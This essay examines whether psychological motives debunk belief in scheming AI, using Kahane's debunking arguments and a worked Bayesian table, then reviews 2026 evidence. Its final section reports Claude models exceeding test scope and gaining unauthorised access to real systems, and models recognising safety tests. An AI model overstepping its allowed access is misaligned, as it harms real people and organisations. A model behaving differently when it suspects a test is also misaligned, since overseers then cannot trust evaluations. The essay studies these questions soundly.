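The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where the belief in it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane illustrates it with the theory that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is correct, anyone who wants to reject Marx's views still has to find flaws in the reasons he gave for them.

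Every belief has causes, and some causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White starts from his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. White remembers that the child's name is Owen, usually a boy's name, and this memory both causes and justifies his belief. If he believed it only because he hoped Tom would have a son, his hope would explain the belief without justifying it.

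Compensatory control theory began with belief in God, which philosophers have long tried to explain away. Kahane quotes Nietzsche, who thought that once people understand how the belief originated, it "falls away". But even if Kay's control threat had raised belief in a controlling God in every replication, that would have shown that people find the belief comforting, which they could do whether or not God exists.

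### When a cause undermines a belief

A belief's origin can still show that it is unjustified. Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin has no justification for the belief, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were. Kahane calls such a process "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Motives can be off track too, as with a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would also admire him for doing the opposite.

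A debunking argument uses this idea to show that a belief is unjustified. It has two premises:

1. A certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. That process is off track.

For AI, the second premise is often plausible. A person who loses a job in a shop or falls seriously ill may feel powerless, but neither event has anything to do with whether a future AI will scheme. The premise is less secure if AI itself makes the person feel powerless, as it apparently did for the British participants who read about a government that depended on AI. They were responding to something that might happen. But a government can depend on AI without any machine scheming, so their feeling is better evidence of a diffuse risk than of an adversary.

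The first premise is harder to establish. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this does not discredit the theory. A debunking argument works only if the off-track process explains the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process contributes to it. The experiment proposed earlier could not show this. If a control threat slightly raised average belief in a scheming AI, the need for order would be one influence among several, and many participants might believe for other reasons.

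The reasons that sustain a belief can also differ from the motive that started it, as when someone starts believing in AI risk because life feels chaotic but stays convinced because of the arguments. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive also shapes the person's reasons. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the person's confidence drops when an argument fails. Someone who becomes less confident after learning that a key experiment was flawed is probably responding to evidence, while someone who always finds a replacement argument and stays just as confident may not be.

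Kahane thinks that the origins of a belief matter most when people have no further reasons to give and must rely on intuition. He is writing about moral beliefs, but forecasts about AI also depend partly on intuition. Two people can agree about how companies train AI and how models behave in tests, yet one puts the chance of a takeover at 5% and the other at 50%, because the treacherous turn seems more plausible to the second. If a need for order explained that impression, the second person could no longer treat it as a reason for the higher figure. They would need another basis for choosing a figure, and 5% would not automatically be right.

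Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person is not justified in believing something. It doesn't show that the belief is false.

### How much a motivated believer's word is worth

Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they have to decide how far to trust those who can. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) examines the practice of discounting what people say because they seem biased. Kahane cites a related point by Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude leaves open whether the attitude is justified. But given such an explanation, we can't defend the attitude by pointing out that everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was justified.

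An example with invented numbers shows how large this discount should be. Suppose you think a danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of one to nine. You then learn that a well-informed person believes in it. You should update the odds as follows:

updated odds = starting odds × P(the person believes if the danger is real) / P(the person believes if it is not)

If informed people have a 60% chance of believing in a danger when it is real and a 20% chance when it is not, their belief is three times as likely when the danger is real. Learning that they hold the belief would then raise the odds that the danger is real from one to nine, or 10%, to three to nine, or 25%.

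Now suppose that half of all informed people would believe in the danger regardless of the evidence, because having an enemy makes the world seem more orderly, while the other half respond to evidence as before. Then 80% will believe in the danger if it is real (the motivated half plus 60% of the others), and 60% will if it isn't. The ratio between these rates falls to 1.33, so learning that one of these people believes in the danger raises your estimate of its probability only to about 13%. The table gives the results for other shares of motivated believers.

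| Share who would believe regardless | Believers if the danger is real | Believers if it is not | Ratio | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 25% |
| 5% | 62% | 24% | 2.58 | 22% |
| 25% | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 13% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

The estimate never drops below the 10% you started with. If everyone would believe in the danger whether or not it was real, their belief is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. Someone who hears about the motive and lowers their estimate to 2% is treating the motive as evidence against the danger, which is the genetic fallacy.

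The 5% row is more realistic than the 50% row because the control experiments have replicated poorly. A motive that made half of all informed people believe regardless would be far stronger than any psychologists have found.

The discount also applies only to the fact that a person holds the belief. If they give an argument that you can check yourself, you should judge it as you would if it came from anyone else.

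In this example, disbelief keeps its full value as evidence because the motive can only produce belief. Anyone who doesn't believe in the danger must be responding to evidence. People who respond to evidence are half as likely to disbelieve if the danger is real (40%) as if it isn't (80%), so learning that one of them disbelieves lowers your estimate from 10% to about 5%, however many other people are motivated. Sceptics' views would therefore be much better evidence than believers' views, but only if sceptics had no motives of their own.

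### Motives for dismissing the danger

Compensatory control theory also suggests a motive for scepticism. People who feel powerless could find order in trusting AI companies, progress or humanity's ability to control its tools, and any of these kinds of trust makes a scheming AI seem less likely.

Suppose a quarter of informed people would believe in the danger whatever the evidence, a quarter would dismiss it whatever the evidence, and half respond to evidence. If you start with a 10% estimate that the danger is real, one person's belief raises it to about 15%, and one person's disbelief lowers it to about 7%. If no one had such motives and everyone responded to evidence, the figures would be 25% and 5%. The motives therefore make both kinds of testimony less informative, which gives you more reason to look at the evidence yourself.

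In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, and answers mostly with incentives. Companies that train large models can use fear to push governments into burdening their competitors, including those that release open models. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. Warnings also attract attention and let people present themselves as saviours. Ng adds commitment and consistency bias, in which people praised for mild warnings feel obliged to stay consistent and become more alarmist over time.

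Most of these incentives affect what people say in public, and a founder who exaggerates the danger to investors may not believe in it. Either way, if the founder would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence of it. But the incentives don't apply equally to everyone who is worried. MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so it has no powerful product to advertise, although it could still benefit from attention.

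People also have incentives to play down the danger. A company may want to reassure its customers and avoid regulation, and a researcher who has spent years calling the fears exaggerated may feel obliged to stay consistent. Ng is open about being "strongly pro open source", and believes that some safety rules would harm open models. The letter's reasoning implies that readers should allow for that commitment.

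In the letter, Ng assumes that takeover scenarios owe more to science fiction than to science. If that assumption is right, the incentives help to explain why informed people believe in the scenarios anyway, but they cannot show that it is right. Ng seems to accept this, writing that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". The substance of the debate has also changed since Ng wrote the letter in 2024.

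### The evidence in late 2026

AI developers and independent testers have recorded AI models doing harmful things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of the company's AI model Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

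Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

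In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the next version, raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

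These incidents support part of MIRI's argument, since MIRI expects capable AI systems to pursue their goals persistently even when this harms people. But an agentic AI adversary also has goals of its own and hides them. In the UK test, the testers gave the model its task, and Anthropic's explanation does not involve a secret goal. In the other four cases, the models may have attacked real systems because they believed what the testers told them about the simulation. The incidents are stronger evidence that an AI can do serious damage while doing an assigned task than that it will plot against people.

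Researchers have also looked for hidden goals more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without the company having noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

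Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but they state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

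The review therefore gives little evidence that current AI is about to seize power, and equally little that companies have solved the problem, since a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability may stop being safe as it improves.

In November, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos 5.2, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk of dangerous behaviour as low. Such ratings depend partly on how models behave in tests, and Mythos 5.2 appears to recognise tests more often than Anthropic's other recent models.

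cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own figures on this. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during safety audits, and a judge scored how far the model treated each situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in size or in direction.

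Passing a test is no evidence of safety if a scheming model would recognise the test and behave well in it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But a scheming model that recognises only some tests should still reveal its scheming in others, so good results can be some evidence of safety. A harmless model may also recognise a test, because tests can look artificial, so recognition alone is not a sign of scheming. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless.

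Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether the belief is true. Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but he describes the company's decisions about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold as ultimately "a function of vibes". When experts have to rely this heavily on judgement, motives for alarm and for reassurance can both influence their conclusions more.

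A person can also think well of today's models and still fear later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. Anthropic's incidents, which came to light after that post, make it somewhat harder to believe that most current models are well aligned. They are weaker evidence on whether to worry about systems that do not exist yet.

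Stronger evidence for a scheming AI would be a model that pursued the same unrequested goal across many unrelated tasks and concealed it only when it believed people were watching. Even that model would not be a superintelligence unless it was also far more capable than the people trying to control it.
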